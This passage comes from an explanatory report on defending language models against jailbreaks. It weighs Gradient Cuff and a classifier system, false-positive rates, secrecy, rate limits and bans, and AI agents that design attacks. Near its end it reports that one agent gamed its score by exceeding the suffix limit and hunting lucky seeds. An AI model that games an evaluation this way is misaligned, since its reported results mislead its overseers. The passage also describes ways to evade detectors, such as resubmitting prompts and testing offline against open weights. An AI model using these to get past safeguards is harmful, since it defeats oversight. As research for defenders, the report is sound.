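| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

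Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system. Nobody found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions in the required detail, and the one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find. This is strong evidence that evasion had become difficult for people who saw only the system's responses, but weaker evidence that the final system was more robust than the others. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, but one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. Experts outside the prize programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

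The refusal rate measured on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 0.05 percent. Hu and colleagues usually set *Gradient Cuff* to a false positive rate of 5 percent, a hundred times higher, and the strictest setting they report is 1 percent. *Gradient Cuff* has a broader task, since it covers any request the model would refuse, while the other system covers only a narrow set of weapons topics. Even so, the operator of a large service would probably have to use *Gradient Cuff* as a second test on prompts already flagged as suspicious, because it would raise too many false alarms if run on all traffic.

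### Secrecy, query limits and bans

An operator can keep the detector's design and threshold secret. For *Gradient Cuff*, secrecy would have hindered a weaker attack but not the most damaging one, adaptive PAIR, which used neither piece of information. Secrecy also makes outside testing harder. Rando and colleagues point out that companies often update their models without saying so, so researchers can't be sure which version they tested and can't reproduce the results.

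If the detector uses fresh random noise for every submission, an attacker can't know the exact test but gets another chance each time they resubmit a prompt. A jailbreak that passes 20 percent of the time has an 89 percent chance of passing at least once in ten tries. The operator could instead compute the noise from the prompt's text and a secret key, so that identical prompts always get the same noise. The attacker would then have to change the prompt for each new try, though a trivial change might be enough.

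Prompt limits and bans for repeated alarms make each attempt take more effort. If 5 percent of successful jailbreaks escape detection and the operator bans an account at the third alarm, an attacker has only a 14 percent chance of getting a jailbreak through before losing the account, and would need about seven accounts on average.

Such a rule is practical only if false alarms are very rare. At a 5 percent false positive rate, someone who sends 60 harmless prompts has a 58 percent chance of triggering at least three alarms. At 0.05 percent, the chance is about one in 200,000. A low false positive rate therefore improves security as well as convenience, because it lets the operator act on repeated alarms.

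Neither measure stops an attacker who can test prompts elsewhere. If the protected model's weights are public, the attacker can run the model and *Gradient Cuff* on their own hardware, search for as long as necessary, and submit only a prompt that has passed the detector many times. The operator would see a single ordinary-looking request.

### When AI agents design the attacks

The price of an undetected harmful answer has two parts:

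price per answer = design cost / number of answers + cost per attempt / evasion success rate

Suppose, for illustration, that an expert charges $10,000 to design an adaptive attack, each attempt costs $0.50, and 5 percent of attempts succeed undetected. One answer then costs $10,010 on average. If an AI agent can design the attack for $500, the cost falls to $510. Reducing the success rate to 0.5 percent would add only $90. Cheaper design would therefore matter most to attackers who want only a few answers.

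Early agents were poor at this work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the papers and code for 75 implementations of image defences and asked for working attacks. One agent broke 75 percent of the 24 defences rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 13 percent of the 51 in original research code. Another broke 54 percent of the exercises and 21 percent of the originals. Showing the agents a published attack on the same defence made no significant difference. The gap between the exercises and the originals suggests that complicated code protected many of these defences from the agents better than their design did.

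A year later, the agents in *Claudini* did much better, but on a different task. They improved general-purpose optimizers and didn't have to work out how an unfamiliar defence functioned. They reached an 80 percent success rate against OpenAI's safety classifier, and a separate run reached 75 percent with a quite different algorithm, so the success didn't depend on a single lucky discovery. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 in a related test.

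The attacks took little compute. Each was limited to 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, which a processor performing 10¹⁴ operations per second would complete in 50 minutes. But they require the target model's gradients, so an attacker can't run them directly against a model whose weights are private.

Neither study tested a jailbreak detector based on loss geometry. *Claudini* argues that attacks designed by agents should be the minimum test for any new defence, and for *Gradient Cuff* that test would be fairly simple to set up. The agent would receive the detector's code and a score that rewards harmful answers to prompts that get past the detector. People would still need to check the agent's work. After running out of real improvements, one agent in *Claudini* began lengthening the suffix beyond the limit and searching for lucky random seeds, which improved its score but didn't help on new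 requests.
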